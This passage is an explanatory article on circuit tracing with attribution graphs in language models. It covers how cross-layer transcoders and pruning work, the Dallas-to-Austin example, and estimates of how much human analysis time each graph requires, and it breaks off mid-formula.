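# Human analysis time as the limit on circuit tracing with attribution graphs

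## How an attribution graph is made and read

Circuit tracing is a method for finding which internal steps led a language model to a particular output. It produces an attribution graph for one prompt and one output token. The graph's points represent pieces of the model's internal activity, and its arrows represent the effect of one piece on another. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to describe the computations inside neural networks in terms a person can follow. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced its version in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model of the time.

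Software computes the graph. A person then has to decide what the points mean, group those that belong together, work out what explanation the arrows support and test it by experiment. The time this takes limits how many outputs anyone can explain with the method.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. The output is the same either way, so someone has to examine the model's internal computation to find out which it did.

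### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words or special characters) and produces new tokens one at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. On the Dallas prompt, "Austin" gets a probability of 98%.

The model has a long vector of numbers at each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. Attention layers move information between positions, so that information about "Dallas" can reach the last word of the prompt, "is", where the answer has to appear. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately, using many simple units called neurons.

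Interpreting a model by recording what each neuron responds to mostly fails, because a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) also mention in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on software for circuit tracing, that neurons often have nonzero values, which makes it hard to tell when one is "on".

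### The replacement model

Circuit tracing therefore replaces the neurons with units that are easier to interpret. These units, called features, belong to a transcoder, a second network that researchers train to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. A transcoder often has 32 or more features for each dimension of the input, but training allows only a few to be active at once. As a result, a feature tends to represent one recognisable concept, though not always. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, contrast transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the model's activity at one place. A transcoder instead replaces a step of the computation, so researchers can trace effects through that step.

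Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Let $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The activations of the features in that layer are

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}),$$

where $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is a matrix of learned encoder weights and JumpReLU leaves a number alone if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Each feature contributes to the output of the MLP in its own layer and in every later layer, with a separate set of decoder weights for each. The estimated output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ is then a sum over the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

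$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}.$$

Training minimises the squared gap between $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ and the true MLP output, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\|\mathbf{W}_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

Because the tanh function levels off at 1, the penalty is roughly a count of the active features. Raising $\lambda$ reduces that number but also lowers accuracy.

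The cross-layer design exists mainly to shorten the graphs. Models often strengthen the same signal over several layers, and transcoders trained separately on each layer need a new feature for it in each one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that the per-layer version gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it misdescribes the original model if that model really does build up the signal step by step.

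Substituting the features for the MLP layers produces a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model with a transcoder of 10 million features, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a varied set of prompts. The researchers had removed tokens from this set that the original predicted too easily or incorrectly. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and left a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

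Errors of this size would build up from layer to layer, so the analysis uses the local replacement model, a version corrected for the one prompt under study. *Circuit Tracing* describes two corrections. The first takes two sets of values from the original model's run on the prompt and holds them constant: the attention patterns (the numbers that set how much each position draws from each earlier one) and the denominators the model uses to rescale its vectors. The second adds the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's output at every layer and token position. With both corrections, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original.

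The two models' outputs match by construction, so the match does not show that they compute the output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point but diverges from it elsewhere. Whether the models use the same computation is the question of faithfulness, and only experiments on the original model can answer it.

### Nodes and edges

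The attribution graph shows how the local replacement model processes its prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the features active at each position, the candidate output tokens and the errors. An error node represents the part of the model's activity that the transcoder did not reproduce. It has outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so an analyst who traces a path back to it can go no further.

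An edge gives the direct effect of a source node $s$ on a target node $t$:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt, and $w_{s \to t}$ is a linear weight, the amount by which the target's input rises per unit of the source's activation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to a model that also handles images, gives the weight for per-layer transcoders as the product of the source's decoder, the frozen model's effect on the signal between them, and the target's encoder. For a cross-layer feature, the weight is the sum of such products over all the layers the feature writes to before the target's layer.

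The edges coming into a feature sum to its total input, and this is what makes the graph more than a diagram of correlations. The reason is fairly simple. The residual stream is itself a sum, to which the input token, the features and the errors have each added something. Attention with fixed patterns only multiplies these contributions by constants as it carries them between positions, and rescaling by a fixed denominator does likewise. The encoder of the target feature is linear too. A linear operation on a sum equals the sum of the operation on each part, so the input to the target splits without remainder into one term per source:

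$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}.$$

The quantity $h_t$ is the pre-activation, the value before the threshold applies. The activation does not split up in this way because the threshold is not linear. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of image-generating diffusion models, decomposes the pre-activation for the same reason. A feature that stayed below its threshold still has a pre-activation, so one can also ask what kept it inactive.

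In an invented example, a Texas feature with activation 6 has a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", which gives an edge of 3. A feature for naming capitals, with activation 4 and weight 0.25, adds 1, and an error node subtracts 0.5. The "Austin" feature's pre-activation is therefore 3.5. If its threshold is 2, it is active, with an activation of 3.5. Without the Texas feature, the sum would be only 0.5, so a reader of the graph would predict that switching off the Texas feature would make the "Austin" feature inactive.

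The calculation also takes little enough compute to do in bulk. Earlier methods set each active feature to zero in turn and reran the model each time. Hanna and colleagues explain that here a single backward pass from a target feature gives the exact direct effects of all earlier nodes on it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) specify in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that these values are exact given the attention patterns and the denominators. An edge can therefore show that information moved from "Dallas" to "is", but the graph doesn't show why the model attended to "Dallas".

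About a hundred features are active at every token position, so even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, too many for anyone to read. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes.

### Reading the Dallas graph

Each feature in the pruned graph is initially identified by a number. The analyst labels it by examining the passages of text on which it is most active and the output tokens it most directly promotes or suppresses. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives an example from the Dallas prompt. Four features were most active on the exact word "capital". Another was active on "capitals", in questions about the capitals of states, and on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province. Another was active on the word in several languages. These features differ slightly, but they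 all seem to play the same role on this prompt, so the researchers grouped them into a supernode labeled "capital".

Other features needed more thought to label. One went into a supernode named "say Austin" because its top output was the token "Austin", which is the property that matters on this prompt. Its activity on landmarks in central Texas would otherwise have suggested a label to do with tourism or geography. A "say a capital" supernode included a feature that promotes the names of US state capitals, another that favours the capitals of countries, and a third whose top outputs looked unrelated but which often became active just before the name of a capital. Several features for different Texas-related contexts, none specific to Dallas or Austin, formed the "Texas" supernode.

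Once the features are grouped, the arrows can be read. The Dallas features activate Texas, with some contribution from features for the word "state". In parallel, "capital" activates "say a capital". Texas and "say a capital" together raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin". Another edge runs straight from Dallas to "say Austin", so the replacement model uses both a path through Texas and a shortcut that bypasses it.

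To test whether these findings about the replacement model also hold for Haiku itself, Lindsey and colleagues changed the activity of a supernode inside Haiku and observed what else changed. They had settled the labels and groups before these interventions. Inhibiting the Dallas supernode (setting its features to a negative multiple of their original value) lowered the activity of the Texas and "say Austin" supernodes and left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Haiku then gave other state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. Inhibiting "capital" lowered "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged.

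A second experiment tested whether replacing Texas with another state would change the capital, as it should if the answer depends on an intermediate Texas step. The researchers ran the analysis again on a prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and found a California supernode in the corresponding spot. When they inhibited Texas and activated California on the Dallas prompt, the model's answer became "Sacramento". They repeated the swap with supernodes from four other prompts, setting the Texas features to −2 times their original value in each case.

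| Put in place of Texas | Strength of the injected features | Top output | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

Features for the three places that are not US states needed four times the steering strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features may fit less naturally into a circuit that was active for a state. Even so, the table would be hard to explain if Haiku had only memorised a sentence about Dallas.

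### Tools for outside researchers

At first only Anthropic could do this work, on its own models with its own software. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 29 May 2025) announced an open-source library, circuit-tracer, and a web interface on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the features of language models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two Anthropic fellows, developed the library, and Decode Research built the interface. Users can compute a graph for a chosen prompt, prune it, label and group its nodes in a browser, and change feature values to see how the output changes. The first release covered two small open models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B. PyPI's later *circuit-tracer* page lists transcoders for models as large as Gemma-3 27B, and Neuronpedia (2026) also offers graphs that trace attention.

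The Dallas result was among the first that outsiders could check. In a joint report from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph for Gemma-2 2B that contains both the Texas step and the shortcut. Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap on the same model. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10, which lowered the probability of "Austin" from 0.441 to 0.087 and made "Sacramento" the most likely output at 0.303. The swap had the same kind of effect as in Haiku, but the effect was weaker and required a stronger intervention.

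Access led people to compute more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the joint report, but someone can compute a graph without yet understanding it.

### The analyst's tasks

Once a transcoder exists and the software has computed the graph, the work that remains comes in this order:

1. Prune. The software removes the nodes and edges of little influence, and the analyst chooses how much to keep.
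2. Label. The analyst works out what each remaining feature stands for. Features in early layers that respond to particular words are easy, as are those in late layers that promote particular words. The abstract ones in the middle take longer and may require a look at their neighbours in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels but generally found human ones more reliable.
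3. Group. The analyst collects features with the same role into supernodes. The right grouping depends on the prompt. In a graph for completing the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts, and the only thing that mattered about them was that the word starts with a D.
4. Propose a mechanism. From the arrows between supernodes the analyst forms a claim about how the model got its answer, such as the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin.
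5. Test it. The analyst intervenes on the supernodes in the original model and compares the effects with what the graph predicts.

Hanna and colleagues describe the labelling and grouping as "highly manual processes". Work on one prompt also carries over poorly to the next. The joint report likens attribution graphs to "execution traces", since a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds two numbers in general. To find the general procedure, someone has to study many related graphs and work out what they share.

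In a larger project, Hanna and Ameisen studied planning in five Qwen-3 models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on tasks such as choosing "a" or "an" before a noun that the model has not yet produced. Software computed a graph for every example in their datasets, but the researchers visualised, grouped and labelled only a subset. To cover the rest, they wrote a rule that selects features that are active at the last position and either promote the expected noun or have it in at least five of their top ten text examples. The rule found features similar to those from the manual search. This was possible because the researchers had designed the task and knew which noun to look for.

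## How long an analysis takes and how often it succeeds

Anthropic published its first estimates of the analyst's time on 27 March 2025, the day it introduced the method. Its announcement for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), estimates "a few hours of human effort" for a prompt of only tens of words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained analyst can pick out the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. Follow-up validation can take longer, but they do not say how much longer.

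The two estimates are compatible if "a few hours" includes some of the testing, though Anthropic did not say what it had counted. The more detailed estimate applies only "when our methods work", and how long the researchers spent on a graph before giving up on it is unknown. It also applies to experienced people. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interface is fairly complex and takes time to learn, so a newcomer would presumably need longer.

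Later papers repeat these numbers without adding new measurements. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) write in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that fully annotating a graph can take one to two researcher-hours, citing the Anthropic paper. This changes the meaning slightly, since a researcher can have a clear overall picture long before labeling and grouping every relevant feature. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite a reported figure of about two hours per prompt for an experienced circuit tracer. That figure seems to come from a Neuronpedia video, probably one of the two in the tutorial series "Attribution Graphs for Dummies". Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists the hosts as researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire AI.

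All of these figures are therefore estimates by people who do the work, or quotations of those estimates, so repeated citations of "two hours" don't independently confirm it. I find it hard to guess which way the estimates might be biased, because Lindsey and colleagues gave theirs while describing how convenient the method is, whereas the later papers cite it to show that manual work is a bottleneck.

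No published study appears to have timed analysts at work. In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues list as an open problem whether the field could systematically measure the time from noticing a new behaviour to finding and validating the correct hypothesis, and use that to compare tools.

There is also no published breakdown of the hours by task, but the size of finished annotations gives a rough sense of the pace. Patel and colleagues examined 15 graphs that people had annotated for the circuit-tracer library and found an average of 33.7 features sorted into 6.6 groups. If a graph like that takes one to two hours, the analyst spends about two to four minutes per grouped feature. This estimate is rough because the hours come from work on Haiku and the feature counts from Gemma-2 2B, and because an analyst also has to look at many features that end up in no group.

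### The share of prompts that succeed

The best-known estimate of the success rate also comes from Anthropic. Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", but say the share is hard to quantify precisely. They don't say how many prompts they tried or what counts as "satisfying".

The one-quarter success rate is hard to generalize because the researchers chose prompts that showed behaviours they wanted to understand, such as rhyming or refusing a request, rather than sampling text at random. The rate might be higher on random text, because many of its tokens are easy to explain, or lower, because it also contains long passages on which nobody has tried the method.

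Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful analyses capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their published diagrams simplify these findings further. Even if every analysis succeeded, most of the computation on each prompt could therefore remain undescribed.

The same paper also gives a figure for one behaviour, planning rhymes. When Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, the researchers found features for the planned rhyme word in about half of the poems they investigated. For the other half, they suggest that the transcoder may have lacked features for those words, or that the model may not always plan. An analyst who finds nothing usually cannot tell which explanation is right, so an unsuccessful analysis is weak evidence that the mechanism is absent.

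The closest thing to a later estimate comes from an exploratory search. Patel and colleagues had software annotate 1,000 graphs for snippets of Wikipedia and had a language model rate how interesting each one was. They then reviewed the top 10 themselves and found 2 interesting. This doesn't establish a success rate of either 20% or 0.2%, because "interesting" is a different standard from "satisfying" and no person looked at the other 990 graphs.

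### Why graphs are slow to read

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graphs still take considerable time and effort to understand, even though they are designed to reduce the load on the reader. This is partly because even a pruned graph can have tens of thousands of edges. Analysts use an interactive interface to follow one path at a time and view a feature's text examples when they become relevant. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graph data "not particularly useful on its own" and count the interface among their most important contributions.

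The features in the graph are also often narrower than the concepts an analyst has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a general "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. They found only features that were active on some of the prompts, and these became more specific as the transcoder grew. This adds to the work of grouping related features, and Ameisen and colleagues think grouping probably also loses information. A different subset of the same related features can be active on the next prompt.

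Other features are too broad. In a graph for the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the researchers included a feature in the "Michael Jordan" group because one facet of it was relevant there, even though the feature is more active on the word "synergy" than on the player's name.

Labels based on text examples are also easy to get wrong. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels by charting each feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they found many mistakes. For instance, they had labeled a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 as representing any sum ending in 5, because the text that followed it in the examples misled them. They also had trouble telling apart features that represent rough magnitudes at different scales. Most subjects have no such chart, and they expect worse trouble with, say, dozens of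 gradations of refusal features. An analyst can get through a graph quickly with rough labels, and they report that even imperfect ones reveal a good deal of structure. Making finer distinctions would take longer than the published estimates.

Once the features have labels, the analyst usually has more than one mechanism to describe. Lindsey and colleagues found several running in parallel on almost every prompt. On the Michael Jordan prompt, one path promotes "basketball" because of the name, and another promotes sports in general because of the word "sport". They also call much of the graph "boring". In a graph for an addition problem, many features indicate only that the text is about mathematics, and many others only make a number more likely as the next token. These features are necessary, but they don't explain how the model arrives at the right number. The analyst has to read enough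 of them to know they can be left out.

### The comparison with an ordinary research project

Lindsey and colleagues say that tracing, at one to two hours, takes "drastically less" time than starting a research project from scratch.

Without circuit tracing, researchers guess what a mechanism might be, then design an experiment to test the guess. If the guess is wrong, they need another guess and often another experiment. The total time is therefore roughly the number of guesses multiplied by the time it takes to test each one. If a researcher needed five guesses and each took ten hours to test, the work would take 50 hours. Circuit tracing moves much of the work to the beginning, when someone trains the transcoder, which every later graph on that model can reuse.

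The rhyming study supports this argument, because a researcher who could only test guesses would have started with the wrong one. Anthropic says that the researchers set out to show that Haiku does not plan ahead. They expected it to write the second line word by word and deal with the rhyme only at the end. Instead, the graph showed features for candidate rhyme words active at the line break, before the second line had begun. Lindsey and colleagues say that, more generally, the graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed. They call this judgment subjective because they neither registered their guesses beforehand nor ran a blinded comparison.

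The argument seems right for someone with a single question about a model, but Lindsey and colleagues do not say how long the alternative takes. The comparison may also become less favourable to attribution graphs. They expect simpler hypothesis-driven methods to remain useful, especially if AI systems help to generate the guesses and automate the tests, which would lower both factors in the multiplication. Even if an analysis is faster than a research project, it may still be too slow for explaining a large number of outputs.

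### What a satisfying account costs

Dividing the time per attempt by the fraction of attempts that succeed gives the average analysis time per satisfying account. The calculations below are illustrative, since both inputs are informal estimates.

Let $h$ be the hours spent on an attempt that succeeds, $f$ the hours spent on one that fails, and $y$ the yield. If every prompt has the same chance of success, an analyst has on average $(1-y)/y$ failures for each success, so the expected cost of a satisfying account is

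$$C = h + f\,\frac{1-y}{y}.$$

When a quarter of attempts succeed, there are three failures per success, so each satisfying account takes $C = h + 3f$, where $h$ is the time for a successful attempt and $f$ is the time for a failed one. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, $C = 4h$. At one to two hours per attempt, that is four to eight hours per satisfying account, not counting any extra time for validation.

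The total time depends heavily on how long analysts are assumed to spend on graphs that fail. If they could recognise a hopeless graph in ten minutes, about as long as the key mechanisms take to appear in a good one, the total would drop to between 1.5 and 2.5 hours. If they instead spent twice as long on difficult graphs as on easy ones, it would rise to between 7 and 14 hours. A tool that only identified hopeless graphs early could therefore save more than half of the total time in the basic case.

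If automation made every attempt ten times faster, the time per satisfying account would fall from 4–8 hours to 24–48 minutes, and 100 prompts would take 10–20 hours instead of 100–200. But those 100 prompts would still yield only 25 satisfying accounts. The other 75 fail mostly because the graph lacks the information needed to explain them, so reading it faster would not help.

Failure on three prompts out of four matters less to a researcher looking for interesting mechanisms than to an auditor who needs to know why a model produced one particular output. The researcher can discard the failures and, if analysis is fast enough, try many variants of a prompt and keep one that gives a readable graph. A variant may help the auditor too, but only if the model handles it by the same mechanism as the original, and the auditor would have to establish that separately.

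Analysis time also grows with the length of the output, because each attribution graph explains only one output token. Reading the graphs for a 1,000-token answer separately would take 1,000–2,000 hours, or 25–50 weeks at 40 hours a week. At a success rate of one quarter, about 250 of the tokens would get a satisfying explanation. Even if analysis were ten times faster, it would take 100–200 hours.

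Nobody would analyse every token of an answer this way. Many tokens only complete a word or a stock phrase, and neighbouring tokens probably share features that an analyst needs to label only once. However, the time estimate is based on short prompts, and graphs grow with the length of the text, so each token in a longer text may take more time. A practical analyst would choose the few tokens that matter most to the answer, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they traced the word "rabbit" at the end of a couplet. Choosing them adds to the work, and the analyst may choose badly. Anthropic says that analysing the thousands of words in modern models' reasoning will require a better method and, perhaps with AI assistance, better ways of making sense of its results.

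### What partial automation can save

The tenfold speed-up above applied to the whole analysis. Most tools automate only some of the tasks, and the remaining ones then limit the gain. Suppose that a share $a$ of the original time goes on tasks that a tool makes $s$ times faster. The rest, $1-a$, takes as long as before, and the automated share now takes $a/s$. The whole analysis speeds up by a factor of

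$$S = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}.$$

This formula is Amdahl's law from computer engineering. The table uses $a = 0.7$, meaning that 70% of the work speeds up. This share is an assumption because no one has published the real figure. The last column is based on two further assumptions, that the yield stays at one quarter and that failed attempts take as long as successful ones.

| Speed-up of the automated 70% | Speed-up of the whole | Time per attempt | Cost per satisfying account |
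|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60–120 min | 4–8 h |
| 2 times | 1.54 | 39–78 min | 2.6–5.2 h |
| 10 times | 2.70 | 22–44 min | 1.5–3.0 h |
| 100 times | 3.26 | 18–37 min | 1.2–2.5 h |
| No time at all | 3.33 | 18–36 min | 1.2–2.4 h |

Speeding up the automated tasks tenfold achieves most of the possible gain. Going from tenfold to a hundredfold saves only about four to eight more minutes per attempt. Even a tool that took no time would have to cover at least 90% of the work to make the whole analysis ten times faster.

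Existing tools are already well into the flat part of this curve for some tasks. Patel and colleagues report that a language model can describe and group a graph's features for about $0.05 if the graph is heavily pruned and about $0.60 if it has about 585 features. At the lower price, annotating 1,000 graphs costs about $50, compared with 1,000–2,000 hours of a researcher's time on the usual estimate. Making grouping cheaper or faster would now hardly change the total, and the share of the analyst's time that grouping used to take matters much more.

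The share of time spent on labelling and grouping depends on whether the analysis includes the experiments that follow. Suppose an analyst spends two hours on a graph, 1.4 of them on labelling and grouping, and then two more hours on experiments. Labelling and grouping take up 70% of the first two hours but only 35% of all four. Automating them completely would cut the total from four hours to 2.6, a speed-up of about 1.5 times, compared with 3.3 times if the experiments are left out.

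If the automated 70% becomes ten times faster but the analyst spends a tenth of the original total time reviewing the labels, the overall speed-up falls from 2.7 to 2.1. Skipping the review would save that time, but the explanation could then rest on wrong labels, like the one for sums ending in 5.

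## Pruning the graph to a readable size

An analyst has to label or dismiss every node that stays in the graph. At the rough rate given earlier of two to four minutes per grouped feature, a graph of 236 nodes would take 8 to 16 hours, and one of 27 nodes would take one to two hours. Software has done the pruning since Anthropic introduced the method, so pruning takes almost none of the analyst's time. But it determines how much work remains, and an analyst will probably never look at a node that it has removed.

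### Ranking nodes by influence

Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the output, which counts indirect paths as well as direct edges. Keeping the nodes with the largest edges into the output would be simpler, but it would lose the steps further back. For example, a Texas feature that affects "Austin" only through other features has no edge to the output, so it would be dropped.

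The calculation starts from a matrix of edge weights, with a row for each target node and a column for each source. The software takes the absolute value of each weight, so that an inhibitory edge counts as much as an excitatory one of the same size, and divides each row by its sum. Each entry of the resulting matrix $A$ is the share of a target's input that comes from one source. The invented "Austin" feature in the first section had inputs of 3, 1 and −0.5, which become shares of 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11.

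The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix $A^2$ adds up all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, because $(A^2)_{ts} = \sum_u A_{tu}A_{us}$, and $A^3$ does the same for three-step paths. Adding all the powers gives the total over paths of every length:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The second form holds because multiplying $I + A + A^2 + \cdots$ by $I - A$ cancels every term except $I$. The series is finite, since edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, so no path can loop. One matrix inversion therefore accounts for all the paths, which would be far too many to list.

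A node's influence is its entry in the output's row of $B$. If the graph has several candidate output tokens, the software averages their rows, weighting each row by its token's probability. Hanna and Ameisen include enough candidates to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten.

The software then ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones whose combined influence stays within a threshold, by default 80% of the total. Next, it prunes the edges between the remaining nodes. It scores each edge by multiplying the edge's share of the target node's input by the target's influence, then keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up about 98% of the total score.

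A small invented graph shows what can go wrong. Suppose the output "Austin" gets 0.6 of its input from a "say Austin" feature ($f_1$), 0.25 from a "say a capital" feature ($f_2$) and 0.15 from an error node. The "say Austin" feature gets 0.6 of its input from the token "Dallas" and 0.4 from a Texas feature ($f_3$). The Texas feature gets all its input from "Dallas", and the "say a capital" feature gets all its input from the token "capital". The ranking below leaves out the tokens.

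| Node | Calculation | Influence | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, "say Austin" | direct | 0.60 | 48% |
| $f_2$, "say a capital" | direct | 0.25 | 69% |
| $f_3$, Texas | 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.24 | 88% |
| Error node | direct | 0.15 | 100% |

The influences add up to 1.24 rather than 1 because the path from Texas through "say Austin" counts towards both nodes. At a threshold of 80%, the software keeps $f_1$ and $f_2$ and drops Texas. The pruned graph then runs straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin", as it would if the model had memorised the answer. A threshold of 90% would keep Texas, but in a real graph it would also keep many other nodes.

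Intermediate steps are especially at risk of being wrongly removed because influence shrinks with each step away from the output. Taking absolute values can cause the opposite mistake. If a feature raises the output along one path and lowers it equally along another, its net effect is zero, but both paths add to its influence. Pruning can then keep the feature even though switching it off would change little.

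Ameisen and colleagues tested the ranking on 20 prompts by switching off each feature in turn and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the change better than the feature's direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. This supports ranking single features by influence, but it doesn't show that the features above the cutoff are enough to explain the output.

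### How much pruning removes

With the default thresholds, pruning typically reduces the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold. If edges were spread evenly over pairs of nodes, removing nine in ten nodes would cut the edges about 100-fold, and the second pass would account for roughly another factor of five. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and set them by hand to balance keeping the important paths against keeping the graph manageable in size.

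They use two scores to measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the input tokens instead of ending at an error node. The completeness score gives partial credit. It takes the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens and averages these shares, giving more weight to influential nodes. If $I_t$ is the influence of node $t$, with the output counting as 1, and $e_t$ is the share of its input that comes from errors, then

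$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t I_t\, e_t}{\sum_t I_t},$$

where the sums run over the nodes that have inputs.

Before pruning, the invented graph has a replacement score of 0.85, because only the error node's 0.15 doesn't trace back to a token. Its completeness score is $1 - 0.15/2.09$, or 0.93. Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph by counting the removed nodes as errors. Removing the Texas node turns 0.4 of the input to "say Austin" into error, which lowers replacement to 0.61 and completeness to 0.79. Replacement falls further because it gives no credit for a path that ends at an error before reaching a token.

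Ameisen and colleagues publish graphs of one prompt at four thresholds. The model's task is to complete an acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group", given the first two letters.

| Threshold for nodes | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The first cuts lower completeness less per node than later ones. Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 removes 181 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.17. Removing another 28 nodes, to reach 27, lowers it by a further 0.12, about four and a half times as much per node.

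An acronym is an easy case, and pruned graphs for other prompts often keep hundreds of nodes. One reason is that the threshold sets the share of influence to keep, not the number of nodes. If 1,000 nodes had equal influence, the 80% rule would keep 800 of them. Influence is spread this widely when many similar features each contribute a little to the same effect, and a feature active at five token positions counts as five nodes. Grouping these nodes into supernodes makes the graph smaller, but that happens after pruning.

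### Influential nodes and interesting ones

Influence measures how much the output depends on a node, and an output can depend heavily on obvious features. The "boring" mathematics features in an addition graph therefore rank high and survive pruning. Ameisen and colleagues remove such features by hand from their published diagrams. They do not score these diagrams for completeness, because omitting necessary but boring nodes would lower the score.

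One suggestion is for software to compare a family of related prompts and ignore the features that appear in all of them. This would remove the mathematics features from a set of addition problems, but it could also remove parts of the mechanism. On prompts about Dallas and Oakland, the Texas and California features would differ, but the "say a capital" feature would appear in both and be left out of the explanation.

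Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, build a comparison of this kind into the ranking. Their method needs a second, corrupted prompt on which the model should give a different answer. A feature $f$ at token position $t$ gets the score

$$S(f,t) = \sum_{s}\left(\Delta a_f(t)\, W_f^{(s)}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{h_s(t)}\mathcal{L}.$$

Here $\Delta a_f(t)$ is the difference in the feature's activation between the two prompts, $W_f^{(s)}$ is what the feature writes at a later place $s$ in the model, and the gradient gives the effect of a small change at $s$ on the measure of the answer, $\mathcal{L}$. A feature that is equally active on both prompts scores zero, even if the answer depends on it. But the analyst has to choose the corrupted prompt, which requires some idea in advance of what matters.

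Chen and colleagues keep a fixed number of features per prompt, rather than enough features to account for a given share of influence. They tested keeping from 50 to 800 features on Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, using cross-layer transcoders. In one of their two tasks, the model must identify which of two people in a sentence receives an action. On this task, the 100 highest-scoring features reproduced the model's output probabilities about as well as 4,000 features picked at random from those active on the prompt, though random selection is an easy baseline to beat.

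Feature sets small enough for a person to read left out most of the behaviour. On the same task, the best 50 features recovered 30% of Llama's preference for the right name over the wrong one and 34% of Gemma's. With 200 features, the figures rose to 43% for Llama and 55% for Gemma. Gemma's results varied widely between prompts.

Some of the features that a small budget loses matter only in combination with others. In Llama, a first-layer feature for words beginning with "J" scored just below the cutoff. It strengthened a later feature for given names, so that the two together did more for a name like "Jacob" than the sum of what each did alone. Chen and colleagues therefore add a second step for features near the cutoff, which measures the synergy between features $b$ and $c$ as

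$$\text{Syn}(b,c) = M(\{b,c\}) - M(\{b\}) - M(\{c\}),$$

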